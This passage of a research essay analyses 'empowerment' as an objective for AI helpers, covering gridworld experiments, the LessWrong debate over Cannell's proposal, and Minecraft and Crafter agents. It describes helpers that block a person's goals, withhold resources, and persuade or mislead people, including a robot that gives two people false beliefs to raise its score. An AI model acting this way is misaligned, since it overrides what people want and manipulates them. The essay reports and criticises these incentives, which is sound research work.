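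Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) report the closest published case of a helper keeping someone from what they want, in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*. They rewarded a helper for the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, would reach. In one gridworld, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor and could get it without help. With a short window and a high discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because an agent in a corridor has few places to go. They also tested the method of Du and colleagues in the same world, and that helper blocked the corridor at every window from three to twelve steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the practical version of that method mixes in the helper's own empowerment, which makes the second result harder to interpret.

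With their own measure, a long enough window solved the problem, because a leader who had walked into the corridor could walk out again. A longer window would not help the woman in the hut, because she cannot get back a stick she has burned. If she has ten sticks, her next fire does not reduce her empowerment measured over a three-step window, but it reduces her empowerment by 0.38 bits over a ten-step window.

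### Counting what the helper will really do

The case for delay depends on the helper's false assumption about what it will do later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this assumption by including the robot's actual policy in the channel between the person's actions and their results. Yang and colleagues also compute empowerment under the policy the assistant follows. If the helper in the hut delays the woman at every step, these methods give her one possible outcome and 0 bits of empowerment, the same as if it had locked the store.

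Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler rule, in which the helper stays where it is throughout the window. Under this rule, a helper that saved sticks by standing in front of the store would also score zero, because the calculation would keep it there.

Including the helper's real policy in the count rules out endless delay, but it doesn't make an open store the best choice. The result also depends on whether the helper's score covers one moment or the whole future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare policies from a single state and note that adding up the scores of all the states visited could change the ranking. Yang and colleagues do add them up. The table adds up the scores for six moments in the hut, starting with three sticks and a three-step window. The woman burns a stick whenever she can, unless the helper has talked her out of it. The count includes the helper's real policy.

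| What the helper does | Start | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks the store, or always delays her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the store open | 4.32 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.64 |
| Opens the store at every second step | 3.32 | 2.00 | 3.32 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 12.64 |
| Hides the matches | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 19.93 |
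| Persuades her to save | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 25.93 |
| Leaves the store open and adds a stick at every step | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 25.93 |

Rationing gives the woman more empowerment than the open store because it makes the sticks last longer. Hiding the matches gives her even more. Without matches, she can only make baskets and rakes, which gives her 10 outcomes from three sticks. Since she doesn't want any baskets or rakes, she leaves the sticks alone and keeps those 10 outcomes indefinitely. Her empowerment is higher than it would have been after two fires, even though the helper has taken away the one thing she wanted to do.

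Under heavy discounting, where each step counts half as much as the one before, rationing earns less in total than the open store (5.53 versus 6.48), but hiding the matches still earns slightly more (6.54).

The helper could even make up for hiding the matches right away by teaching her to carve spoons. She would then have three uses for a stick and 20 outcomes, as she did at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their example, a robot can let a person pursue any of four goals, or it can block all four and give her a board of seven on-off switches unrelated to them. Over three steps, the goals give her 3.70 bits of empowerment and the switches give her 9, so a robot that maximized her empowerment would block her goals and give her the switches.

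A helper whose score depends on a person's attainable goals may also withhold things from her. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it ends nearly all the others. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a person who can otherwise attain about 100 goals, the robot supplies the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given step is below roughly one in a million. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the matches have the same structure. They add outcomes while she holds them and remove outcomes when she uses them, and the calculation has no term for how much she wants a fire.

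### Persuading her not to spend

Persuasion leaves the woman's options unchanged. She still has her sticks and matches, and the door is open, but she now believes she should save. Potential empowerment depends on what she could do, so it stays at 4.32 bits whether we count her options with the helper idle or with all its future actions included. No policy in the table scores higher, and only reliable restocking scores as high. If the helper can't bring a stick at every step, persuading her not to light fires scores highest.

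The score doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. The helper could tell her truthfully that a hard winter is coming, or falsely that the smoke is poisonous. Either way, she keeps the sticks and can reach the same 20 outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which a robot has a reason to mislead people, again using their goal-based score. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the robot leads each of them to expect a refusal. Both then cooperate, and the robot's score is higher than if they had known the truth. Heitzig and Potham propose penalizing the robot for the gap between what people believe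 about each other and what they will do. In the hut, a similar penalty could discourage the lie about the smoke, but it would not discourage honest nagging.

Effective empowerment changes this incentive. The woman scores zero if she always burns a stick, and she still scores zero if the helper persuades her always to wait. If she picks among her four actions at random, she scores 4.14 bits over three steps. A helper with this objective therefore has no reason to turn her into a saver, but it could raise its score by making her less sure of what she wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues use measures that also depend on the leader's own policy, and in a world without chance one of them equals effective empowerment.

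### A cold night

So far the woman has burnt sticks only for comfort. Now suppose that she has three sticks and one night is so cold that she will die without a fire. Ji and colleagues point out that a dead agent has no control over anything and so has no empowerment. If she lights a fire, she wakes with two sticks and 3.32 bits of empowerment. If she does anything else, she has 0 bits, so the first stick she burns now counts as a gain.

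The next evening is mild, and she burns a second stick because she likes to sit by a fire. This leaves her with one stick and four possible outcomes, so her empowerment falls by 1.32 bits to 2 bits. Both fires use the same amount of wood, and she might enjoy the second more, but only the first fire's warmth affects what she can do afterwards.

A helper's advice would change just as sharply. On the cold night, she would die if her fire came one step late or if the helper persuaded her to save her sticks. An empowerment-maximizing helper would therefore make sure she had her fire, ideally by bringing a fourth stick and burning that, so that she kept her three. On the mild evening, it would go back to discouraging her from burning a stick.

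Before the cold night, the woman has 13 possible outcomes over the next three steps, including three in which she dies. Lighting the fire leaves her with 10. A penalty for any drop in the number of possible outcomes from the previous state would therefore penalize the fire that saved her life, just as it would penalize the hungry shopper's loaf.

### The nearest published worlds

A search found no published gridworld with both a helper of this kind and a store that the person can use up, although one may exist. In the worlds of Du and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, the assistant moves obstacles. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and got out of the way, without being told where she wanted to go. Opening the door used up nothing that she might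 have wanted to keep. The apple in the dead-end corridor disappears when the leader eats it, but there is only one, and the leader has no other use for it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues came closer with a test that has resources but no map. Two consumers each want two of three types of resource. At every step, a helper receives one unit of each type and can give it to either consumer or throw it away. When the helper gave out units at random, 33.6% of the consumers' attempts to consume a resource failed. A helper trained on the consumers' own rewards reduced this to 8.1%. Helpers trained only to increase the consumers' choice did about as well, at 7.1% to 8.2%. The standard deviations were about 18 percentage points, so the small differences among the trained helpers mean little.

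These helpers supplied the consumers without discouraging consumption, which is a good sign, but the rules gave them little reason to discourage it. Each consumer could hold only one unit of each type, so neither could build up a store. New units also arrived at every step, as in the hut where the helper keeps adding sticks. A harder test would let the consumers keep unused units and supply new ones more slowly than the consumers want to use them.

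*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) also uses a gridworld with food and a partner to feed, but it has no score for options. One agent can fetch food from the far end of a row of five cells, then eat it or pass it to a partner who cannot reach it. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so a meal lasts about 33 steps. The learning signal depends on how far the agents' energy is from a set level, so too much food is as bad as too little, and the episode ends if energy strays too far in either direction. Under a rule like this, the woman in the hut would have a reason to light a fire whenever she was cold, and an unburnt stick would be worth only the warmth she could later get from it.

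## The proposal that AI should maximize human empowerment, and the dispute over spending

In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that an advanced AI would be safe if its objective were to empower people. Several commenters objected that such an AI would aim for people to save their resources and never use them. Cannell partly agreed and said this was why the title included "(almost)".

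### Why almost any goal calls for the same means

Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail round the world both do better with health, money, knowledge and allies. Cannell argues that as people plan further ahead, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals merge into a single "golden path", which empowerment estimates directly. A safe AI therefore "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to secure the means for people to pursue the goals they choose.

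Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem in the same way. Natural selection favours having descendants, but no infant can plan for that. At about 100 brain cycles per second, reproduction at age 32 is some hundred billion cycles away. People therefore evolved drives for status, curiosity and fun, which he interprets as approximations to empowerment. The main exceptions he allows are sexual attraction and the love and altruism that bind people to family and allies.

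Cannell also expects a capable AI to pursue its own empowerment by default, using a model of the world that includes itself and other people. An altruistic AI would differ only in having other people's empowerment as its objective instead of its own. He compares this to the golden rule, because the AI would do for a person what it would want done if it were that person and "selfish or sufficiently long-termist". The dispute about spending is largely about people who don't meet that condition.

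As evidence, he cites simulated agents that used keys, escaped predators and learned to walk while pursuing some version of empowerment, and the helper that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained. In worlds like these, keeping options open and reaching a goal usually require the same actions, so these examples are a weak test of what happens when reaching the goal uses something up.

### Steiner's objection

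Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, objected that people usually spend power when they use it. He argued that an AI that maximized someone's empowerment would push her to gather resources and oppose her using them. It would also prefer her to want power for its own sake, because then she would never be tempted to spend it. Steiner expected that his original goals would all be gone under such an AI, so he would end up the same whether he had started as a human, a sadist or an agent that wanted only paperclips.

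Cannell accepted the first half of this. He wrote that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending", and that an agent that cared only about a person's empowerment would always choose long-term empowerment over a short-term gain such as a $100 meal.

Cannell disputed the second half, replying that an AI of this kind would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, although it might have a reason to change how strongly they prefer sooner to later. That smaller change would be enough to keep the woman in the hut from ever lighting a fire, because she could still love fires but always prefer to have one tomorrow. In his post, Cannell also grants that an AI could easily use "some clever words" to steer people towards empowerment, and that it might eventually try to alter their minds. He expects instrumental convergence to keep such changes in people's long-term interest.

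Another commenter asked how the formula would distinguish an AI that used Monday to gather resources for someone and gave them to her on Tuesday from one that used Monday to brainwash her into wanting more power, so that she gathered more for herself. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce the wealth directly. His answer works well for earning but doesn't cover saving. However fast the AI can earn, a stick that the woman leaves unburnt still adds to her store. In the hut, persuading her to save scored as high as bringing her a new stick at every step.

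### Savings with no best date to spend them

Cannell's main defence is that over a long enough horizon, a plan to increase someone's power is also the best plan for whatever she wants. Let V(wₜ) be how much she values the state of the world at time t, let P(wₜ) be her power in that state, and let β be a discount factor below 1. For a wide class of values, Cannell claims, the following holds as β approaches 1:

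best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

Savings that grow every year are a hard case for this claim. Suppose a woman has $100 in an account that grows by 5% a year, and she can spend it only once, on something whose value to her is proportional to its price. If β is her yearly discount factor, waiting a year multiplies that value by 1.05β. When β is above about 0.952, waiting another year is always better, but she gets nothing if she never spends. Her goal therefore has no best plan for the empowerment plan to match. An adviser who cared only about her purchase, and who compared this year with next, would tell her to wait every time. An AI that cared only about her power would give the same advice, and if she followed it she would never buy anything.

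If she must spend the money within thirty years, her goal has a best plan, which is to save until the last moment and then buy something for $432. An AI that counts her options afresh each year would also have her save for thirty years. The only difference is that it would then have her keep the $432, so she would not get what she wanted.

Few people want to spend everything at once, and a more realistic pattern supports Cannell's argument better. Suppose that there is no deadline and that each doubling of her yearly spending adds the same amount to her satisfaction. By a standard result in economics, she should then spend a share 1 − β of her savings each year. That is 10% if β is 0.9 and 1% if β is 0.99, so the best plan for a very patient person comes close to saving everything, though never all of it. With $100,000, the same 5% growth and a β of 0.99, she would spend $1,000 in the first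 year and about $3,200 a year three decades later. The empowerment plan saves only slightly more, but it has her spend nothing, and all of her satisfaction comes from spending.

Cannell wrote in a later exchange that long-term utility never calls for people to cash in their empowerment. But in the last two examples it does, even for someone extremely patient. Convergence is a good reason to let an AI help people build their savings, but it doesn't determine when they should stop.

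### Matching the AI's patience to the person's

Cannell's second reply is that designers could tune the AI's discount rate to match the person's. Suppose the woman with $100 has a β of 0.9. To her, $105 next year is worth $94.50 today, so she should buy now. An AI that used the same β but scored her options would still advise her to wait, because buying leaves her with no money and so fewer options from then on. The discount rate determines how much a benefit counts at each date, but the score never includes her enjoyment of the purchase as a benefit.

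Cannell writes that the tuned AI would want people to give up some long-term options or wealth "for some short term optionality/wealth". That trades later options for earlier ones, but the woman wants to trade options for the thing itself. He also warned that too much discounting breaks the convergence between power and goals. His first reply needs a β close to 1, while his second needs a β as low as the person's own, so the two replies can't both work for an impatient person.

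Stephen Zhao, another commenter, raised a related problem about how far ahead the AI should look. A cut-off that is too short makes the measure short-sighted, but with one that is too long, the AI "stops you from ever spending your money". A fixed cut-off also creates odd cases. Suppose the AI looks twelve months ahead, and a man needs his savings for a house he can buy in thirteen months. This month the AI would treat his savings as irrelevant to buying the house, and next month as essential, although his plans haven't changed. Zhao thought the cut-off might have to vary with the situation, and that this would be hard to build.

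Cannell answered that death sets a natural limit, since a person's empowerment collapses when she dies. But he expects a well-designed AI to work on removing that limit, for instance by transferring minds to computers, and he expects people who might live forever to discount the future less. Both changes would bring back the problem of the account with no best date for spending. A commenter called JenniferRM doubted that people have a consistent utility function. If they don't, there may be no single discount rate to match, since the same person can discount the future differently when saving for a pension than when choosing lunch.

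Cannell later gave the example of an AI built to maximize people's empowerment in 2048, regardless of how they used it in 2049. A fixed date avoids some of these difficulties, including the endless postponement, but the AI would still discourage spending before 2048. At 5% growth, a $50 dinner in 2026 would leave someone $146 poorer in 2048, and the AI would count only that loss. Cannell suggested replacing the single date with a continuous schedule and adding a learned model of what people want in the short term. If the schedule keeps moving forward, the postponement returns, so the learned model would have to prevent it.

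### A dinner with friends and a meal eaten alone

In his third reply, Cannell argues that most apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. A dinner with friends turns money into social ties, which may later bring help or introductions. Zhao had mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, where they have few options until they surface. Cannell replies that they are buying knowledge and a great story to share. He accepts that some spending is a real loss, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home.

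This reply covers purchases that are partly investment. A modeller who left friendships out of the output variable would wrongly count the whole price of the dinner as lost. Including them makes the loss smaller. But the friendships, like the applicant's degree, were already within the diner's reach before she paid, so unless chance plays a part, the dinner can raise her score only over a short time horizon.

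An AI that approved of the dinner would also do so for an odd reason, because it would value the dinner as an investment in her future options. Suppose she can afford one dinner this month, either with an old friend who is about to emigrate for good or with a stranger who owns three companies. The stranger is probably the better investment. Steiner made a similar point by comparing Cannell with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who explained the appeal of art and music through the discovery of surprising regularities that let a listener compress what she hears. Steiner replied that music is compressible, but an AI that optimized for surprising compressibility would produce something else. Likewise, friendship gives people more power than loneliness does, but an AI looking for the most empowering way to live might not choose friendship.

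Cannell gave no estimate of how much spending is conversion. He thought the meal eaten alone would matter less to posthumans, who could have almost any pleasure at any time for free. If a pleasure uses nothing up, enjoying it removes no options, so he is right that the conflict would disappear for them, but it would remain for anyone who still has to pay for meals.

### Learning what people want in the short term

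In his last reply, Cannell proposes that the AI learn what people want in the near future and rely on empowerment for the rest. This is his strongest reply, because it adds the missing benefit to the score. The division is also sensible because people's values drift, so errors in a model of them grow with time. Cannell argues that short-term values are much easier to model. Keeping someone's options open is reasonable when her future wishes are unknown, and Ji and colleagues' result supports this where the possible rewards are evenly spread.

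This means giving up the original claim that an AI need not learn people's values in detail. The AI now needs information about how much the woman in the hut wants a fire, and its designer has to decide how many bits of empowerment that is worth. Suppose the AI compares the value of a fire with the drop in her empowerment immediately afterwards, measured over a window at least as long as her store of sticks will last. If a fire is worth half a bit, the AI will favour one only when she has at least eight sticks. If it is worth a tenth of a bit, she needs forty-two. The number of sticks she needs therefore depends on the exchange rate, which the definition of empowerment doesn't specify.

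The division between short and long term creates another problem. Suppose a couple want to pay a non-refundable deposit now for a trip in two years, and an AI's learned values cover only the coming year. The deposit reduces the couple's options now, but they would enjoy the trip in the period where only options count. The AI would object to the booking, though it might approve of the same trip if they could pay on the day.

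The commenter who asked about Monday and Tuesday later suggested that a good enough model of human values would make the empowerment term unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that aimed at human flourishing would give people power anyway, as a means to that end. Nobody has shown that an AI could learn a model that good, and the case for empowerment is strongest if it can't.

### Choosing to have fewer options

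By the end of the exchange, Cannell accepted that an individual's empowerment was incomplete as a goal. His critics did not dispute that money, health and knowledge help with most goals. Zhao thought empowerment could be useful in designing safe AI, but denied that it was "a safe target for optimization". Zhao's examples included Du and colleagues' simulated lunar lander, which hovered instead of landing when its assistant gave empowerment too much weight.

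They still disagreed about whether it matters when someone wants fewer options. Zhao argued that people need to be able to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences. An environmentalist who has herself tied to a tree gives up her freedom of movement on purpose, and the protest would mean little if she could leave whenever she liked. Cannell expected such conflicts to fade if an AI followed what people would want after learning more and thinking for longer. He thought people who could better foresee and steer the future would become more patient, and their wishes would then agree more closely with empowerment. He also wrote that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway. The commenter with the Monday example replied that those same values determine whether the future is worth having.

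The hardest case in the thread was a person who wants to die, which means giving up every option at once. JenniferRM asked how the AI would respond if she chose to die after 500 years of a full life. Cannell predicted that an AI devoted solely to her empowerment would not want her to give up, which he considered a point in its favour. He imagined a contented man named Bob who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray has caused a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, so an AI that respected his earlier wishes would step in. Elsewhere in the thread, Zhao noted that several countries allow euthanasia and considered it sometimes the moral choice.

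Cannell's argument about Bob depends on what Bob wanted before the tumour, which an AI could learn only by studying his values. The same test favours spending in the case of the woman in the restaurant. She had looked forward to her dinner all week, so an AI that respected her earlier wishes would let her order it.

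## Agents in building games: what they gather and what they use

The people in Cannell's thread argued about spending mostly from imagined cases. Two experiments, published twelve years apart, show what simulated agents do with materials when they maximize their own empowerment. Both take place in worlds modelled on Minecraft, a computer game in which players dig up blocks and build with them. Neither experiment measures how spending affects a human's empowerment, so they bear on the dispute only indirectly, but they do show when an agent's empowerment rises because it uses materials and when it rises because it has them in store.

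### A world with room for one block

In 2014, Salge and colleagues built a world of cubic cells, each empty, full of earth or occupied by the agent. On each turn the agent could move in one of four directions, do nothing, or take a block from one of the six neighbouring cells. It could carry only one block at a time, and could then put it down in an empty neighbouring cell or destroy it. Blocks stayed where the agent put them, even in mid-air, but the agent fell one level per turn when it had nothing beneath it.

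The agent had an exact model of these rules. Before each turn, it took the state that each possible action would lead to, simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from there, and counted the different locations where they ended. It used the logarithm of that count as its estimate of the state's empowerment and chose the action with the highest estimate. With twelve possible actions, there are about 15 quadrillion such sequences, so it tried only a tiny fraction. Because only final locations counted, a block in the agent's inventory could raise the estimate only by helping the agent reach more locations.

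Salge and colleagues gave this agent three different bodies and let each one act for 1,000 turns. The world was three cells wide, three deep and eight high, and the bottom five levels were solid earth.

One version of the agent could fly. It usually dug down through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks it removed, because blocks only get in a flying agent's way. Under the published rules, digging from the surface to the bottom would take at least 14 actions, since the agent has to take each block, move down and destroy the block before taking the next. Once the shaft was clear, the same trip took five moves. The agent often left the corners of the world intact, because the extra room there was not worth leaving the middle for.

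Another agent, whose body could not climb, mostly stayed where it was. If it dug a hole, it would fall in and never get back to the surface. Its score still included the places it could reach by digging. An exact count gives 54 locations within 15 actions, nine on the surface and 45 below, or 5.75 bits. After digging one hole, it could reach only the 45 below, or 5.49 bits. So it kept its higher score by staying on the surface, where it would only ever visit nine locations. It resembles the shopper who never buys, because her score over a long window already includes everything she could do with her coins.

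Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started. That would reduce this agent's count to the nine surface locations. In the keepsake shop, a woman with one coin cannot return from any of her four possible purchases, so her sustainable empowerment is zero both before and after she buys the glass fish. Buying no longer lowers her score, but only because this variant doesn't count the purchases she could make with the coin.

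The third body, which could climb one block at a time, found the most uses for earth. It dug down first and then built staircases from the blocks, which let it reach the upper levels. In a typical run its estimated empowerment rose until about turn 700, and from then on the body stayed near the top of its staircase.

### Why putting a block down raised the score

In another test, a stream of lava divided the world into two unequal parts, and the climbing agent started on the smaller side. An agent next to lava died and could no longer move. The climbing agent usually took a nearby block, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly all the agents did this almost immediately.

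The agent compared only the states one action ahead, so it had no plan to build a bridge, but each step towards one raised its score. While the block was still in the ground, a random sequence could reach the far side only by picking up the block, carrying it, placing it and crossing, in that order and within 15 actions. With the block already in hand, more of the 1,000 sequences succeeded, and those that did had more actions left to spread out on the other side. Placing the block raised the score again for the same reason.

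This may seem to conflict with the proof that a person's own acts never add to what she can reach. That proof assumes an exact count and no time limit, while this agent had a 15-step window that restarted on every turn. It also missed outcomes that were hard to find by chance. If a random sequence ends at some location with probability p, the chance that m samples find that location is

1 − (1 − p)^m

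With 1,000 samples, the agent has a 63% chance of finding a location that one random sequence in 1,000 reaches, but only a 1% chance of finding one that one in 100,000 reaches. An action that makes a place easier to reach can therefore raise the estimate even if an exact count already included that place. For example, an exact 15-step count would have included the bottom of the flying agent's shaft from the start, but a random sequence would almost never contain the 14 actions needed to reach it.

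The agent also lost very little by building, because it could pick up the blocks it had placed, much as a shopper can return a purchase for a full refund. Only destroying a block used it up permanently. The flying agent did this regularly, but it had no use for blocks.

Using a block could also save the agent's life. In a third test, lava spread over the surface from the far corner, and no agent touched it in about 50 trials. Most agents put down a block and stood on it, sometimes doing nothing else for the rest of the run. Others dug a hole, sealed it above them and tunnelled. In one of the tunnelling runs, the estimate for every available action was very low when the agent dropped into its hole, then recovered as it dug.

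### When a spare block counts

The climbing agent had no reason to collect more blocks than it needed for getting about. A different output variable could have given it one. Suppose an agent on the bank of a stream has three blocks in a bag. If it lays one in the water, it has a permanent bridge. It can also throw blocks into deep water, where they are lost. This table gives its number of possible outcomes when the window is long enough for it to do everything it can:

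| Output variable | Keeps all three blocks for now | Has laid one as a bridge | Has thrown one away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank the agent is on | 2 (1.00 bit) | 2 (1.00 bit) | 2 (1.00 bit) |
| Number of blocks in the bag | 4 (2.00 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
| Both | 7 (2.81 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |

If only location counts, the agent scores the same with one block as with three, so building the bridge doesn't lower its score. If the time window is too short to lay the block and cross, building would even raise the score. If only the inventory counts, each block adds to the score even if the agent has no use for it, and building the bridge scores the same as wasting a block. If both count, building the bridge scores higher than wasting a block, but keeping all three blocks still scores highest. Hoarding is therefore favored when the output includes the inventory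 and the agent cannot refill it.

An item in the output adds to the score only if the agent can change it. Klyubin and colleagues also tested their grid with a box that the agent could not push. Scores were lower near the box because it blocked the agent's way, and including the box's position in the output did not change them.

Salge and colleagues suggested letting their agent sense the blocks around it, which could lead it to build a wider variety of structures. Sensing the blocks could also have stopped the flying agent from destroying them, because every block it could move would then have let it produce different outcomes.

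*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes an empowered agent that fetched a tool that would soon let it do more and used materials to stay safe. The output was the whole picture of a small world, five steps ahead. In one test, a locked door separated two rooms and the agent could pick up a key. Empowerment was highest around the key at first, and near the door once the agent had the key. In other tests, the agent laid bricks to hold back flowing lava. Later papers often cite this experiment for the broader claim that empowered agents gather resources, but there was only one key for one door, and the tests did not involve building up a store.

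### Two policies for one agent

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues cite that experiment and set out to show gathering in a much larger world. Their main test used a fast version of Crafter, a survival game that Hafner designed for AI research (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The player collects wood, stone and other materials, makes tools, and has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid monsters. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond.

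This world is too large to count every outcome, so Ji and colleagues estimate empowerment from skills. Each skill is a way of behaving, selected by a list of random numbers, z. The agent draws z and keeps it fixed while acting, but still reacts to what happens around it. The skills start out much alike, and training makes them different.

The training uses a classifier, a neural network that guesses z from the state in which the skill began and a later state. If it guesses well, different skills must have different results. Let s₀ be the starting state, S₊ the later state, p(z) the probability of drawing z, and q(z | s₀, s₊) the probability that the classifier gives it after seeing the result. Then

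I(Z; S₊ | s₀) ≥ expected value of log₂ [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)]

One policy carries out the skills, and its reward is higher when the classifier can tell them apart. If the classifier gives the skill the agent used eight times its original probability, that result contributes log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The average reward over many skills is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state.

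A second policy does the gathering. At each state this policy reaches, the program draws eight skills and averages the first policy's expected performance on them from that state. This average is the gathering policy's reward, so it learns to reach states that are good starting points for many skills.

In each Crafter episode, the gathering policy acts for the first 100 steps. The program then draws a skill at random, and the skill policy carries it out for up to 900 steps. Each policy helps to train the other, because the skills begin in the places that the gathering policy reaches, and their success there determines the gathering policy's reward.

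The classifier saw only the agent's inventory, as 12 numbers, one for each of the game's six materials and six tools. In its training data, the later state came on average 20 steps after the first. Some uses of material help the agent only much later than that. According to the rules of Crafter in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a planted sapling takes 300 steps to become edible. Only about one training pair in five million would span that many steps.

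### What the Crafter agents did

Over the two phases, the agents unlocked an average of 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements across five training runs with different random seeds, each tested in 128 new worlds. The best earlier result for an agent with no reward from the game was about 5.5, reported by Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*. They rewarded their agent for reaching situations from which its future was hard to predict, rather than for empowerment, which is high when the agent can determine its future by choosing a skill.

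The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ji and colleagues report their result at a billion game steps and say they trained the same way as the earlier method, but their settings list two billion steps per run. They also used 0.9 extra simulated steps per game step to train the classifier. For comparison, Hafner's human experts unlocked about 14 achievements, though they could play for up to 10,000 steps.

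Unlocking many achievements is also not the same as having high empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left out a correction in the skill reward, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the program's scores no longer gave a lower bound on empowerment. The better evidence is that the corrected estimate and the number of achievements rose together during training.

The agents' estimated empowerment rose as they collected wood, saplings and other materials. They also built crafting tables and used them to make tools. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself at night with plants and tables, an arrangement Ji and colleagues call a house. Agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. Another agent, rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but not to make more complex things. The house, tool and survival examples each come from a single run, though selected pictures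 from the other four runs also show agents placing objects around themselves.

The choice of output, which here is the agent's inventory, helps to explain these behaviours. Tools stay in the inventory, so making a wooden pickaxe registers as one less piece of wood and one more pickaxe. Tables and walls don't, so an agent that walls itself in with stone appears to have lost the stone. The wall adds to empowerment only if it keeps the agent alive or lets it do more with its inventory later, as the woman's fire did on the cold night. Food, water and health are not in the output either, so a meal counts only for what it enables the agent to do.

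When empowerment counts the inventory, a full bag can score lower than a partly full one. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists possible goals for the same game, with up to nine of each material. Suppose that nine is the most an agent can carry, and that at each step it can pick up a stone, put one down or wait. With a three-step window and no stones, it can end with zero to three, which is four outcomes, or 2 bits. With five stones it can end with two to eight, which is seven outcomes, or 2.81 bits. With nine it can end with six to nine, which is again 2 bits. An agent with a full bag would therefore increase its empowerment by putting some stones down. In the hut, by contrast, the woman could burn sticks but not replace them, so the fullest store was always the best.

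Ji and colleagues also tried two output variables with a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in an arena with a ball. When the output included all 42 measurements of the scene, the gathering policy took the ant to the middle of the arena, and the skills then took it off in different directions. When the output was only the position of the ball, the gathering policy took the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. The ball started in the middle of the arena in this second test, so the ant went to the same area both times and the difference was in what the skills did there.

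### Who decides when to stop gathering

Ji and colleagues write that the first policy accrues empowerment and the second spends it. In their plots, the estimated empowerment rises during the gathering phase and falls once a skill begins, as we would expect from the example of the shopper's purse. But the plots come from one training run, with four skills for each task, so they don't show how often this pattern occurs.

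The descriptions of spending also come from tasks in which the agents have no materials to use up. In one task, an ant walks away from the middle of the arena. In another, it kicks a ball away, and in a third, a robot gripper moves close to three blocks and then knocks them in different directions. The agent gives up a good position in each case, but an ant that has walked to the wall can walk back. Part of the fall in empowerment could come from how the program estimates it. The estimate is a lower bound that depends on the skills the agent has learned, so it can be low in a place where the agent has many options but has not yet learned to use them.

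In Crafter, the agent both gathers and uses material in each phase. In one episode that Ji and colleagues show in detail, it collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword during the gathering phase. After the switch, different skills led it to plant a sapling, make a pickaxe, build a furnace, sleep, fight or collect stone. The gathering policy used material when this made more outcomes available in the near future, as the shopper did when she bought the catalogue under a short window.

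The experimenters, not the agent, decided when to switch policies. They fixed the switch at step 100 to train skills in places the agent could reach. When they trained the two policies in separate episodes instead, the gathering policy became unreliable. In Crafter it unlocked few achievements, and with the ant it never reached the middle of the arena. So the switch helps the method learn, but it isn't evidence that an agent maximizing its potential empowerment would start spending by itself.

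Judging by its objective, the gathering policy would probably not hand over control, even if it could choose when to do so, as long as the skills would lower its score. The objective adds up the estimated empowerment of the states the agent visits, with less weight on later ones, and includes no reward for carrying out a skill. In the arena, the policy goes to the middle and stays there, and in the block task the gripper stays beside the blocks. In their companion paper, Ji and colleagues trained such a policy on a simulated hill, and it climbed to the top, like their hiker.

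The skill policy also gives the agent no reason to spend on anything in particular. A random draw decides whether the agent builds a furnace or goes to sleep, and its reward depends on whether the classifier can identify the draw from what is left in the inventory. If two skills leave the same inventory, the classifier cannot distinguish them, even if the agent is fed after one and hungry after the other.

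## The sushi belt: a person's meal as lost reachability

The agents in the building games earned reward for having options. Researchers have also tried penalizing agents for closing options off, so that AI systems would do less unnecessary damage while carrying out tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room with vases in its path, but whose reward doesn't mention vases. Their paper, released in 2018 and revised in 2019, tests whether a penalty on lost reachability could protect fragile things without a list of them all. In one of their test worlds, a sushi restaurant, some versions of the penalty made the agent take a hungry person's food away.

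### The price of a glass fish

At every step, the agent in these tests receives its task reward r minus a penalty:

r − β · d(s; s′)

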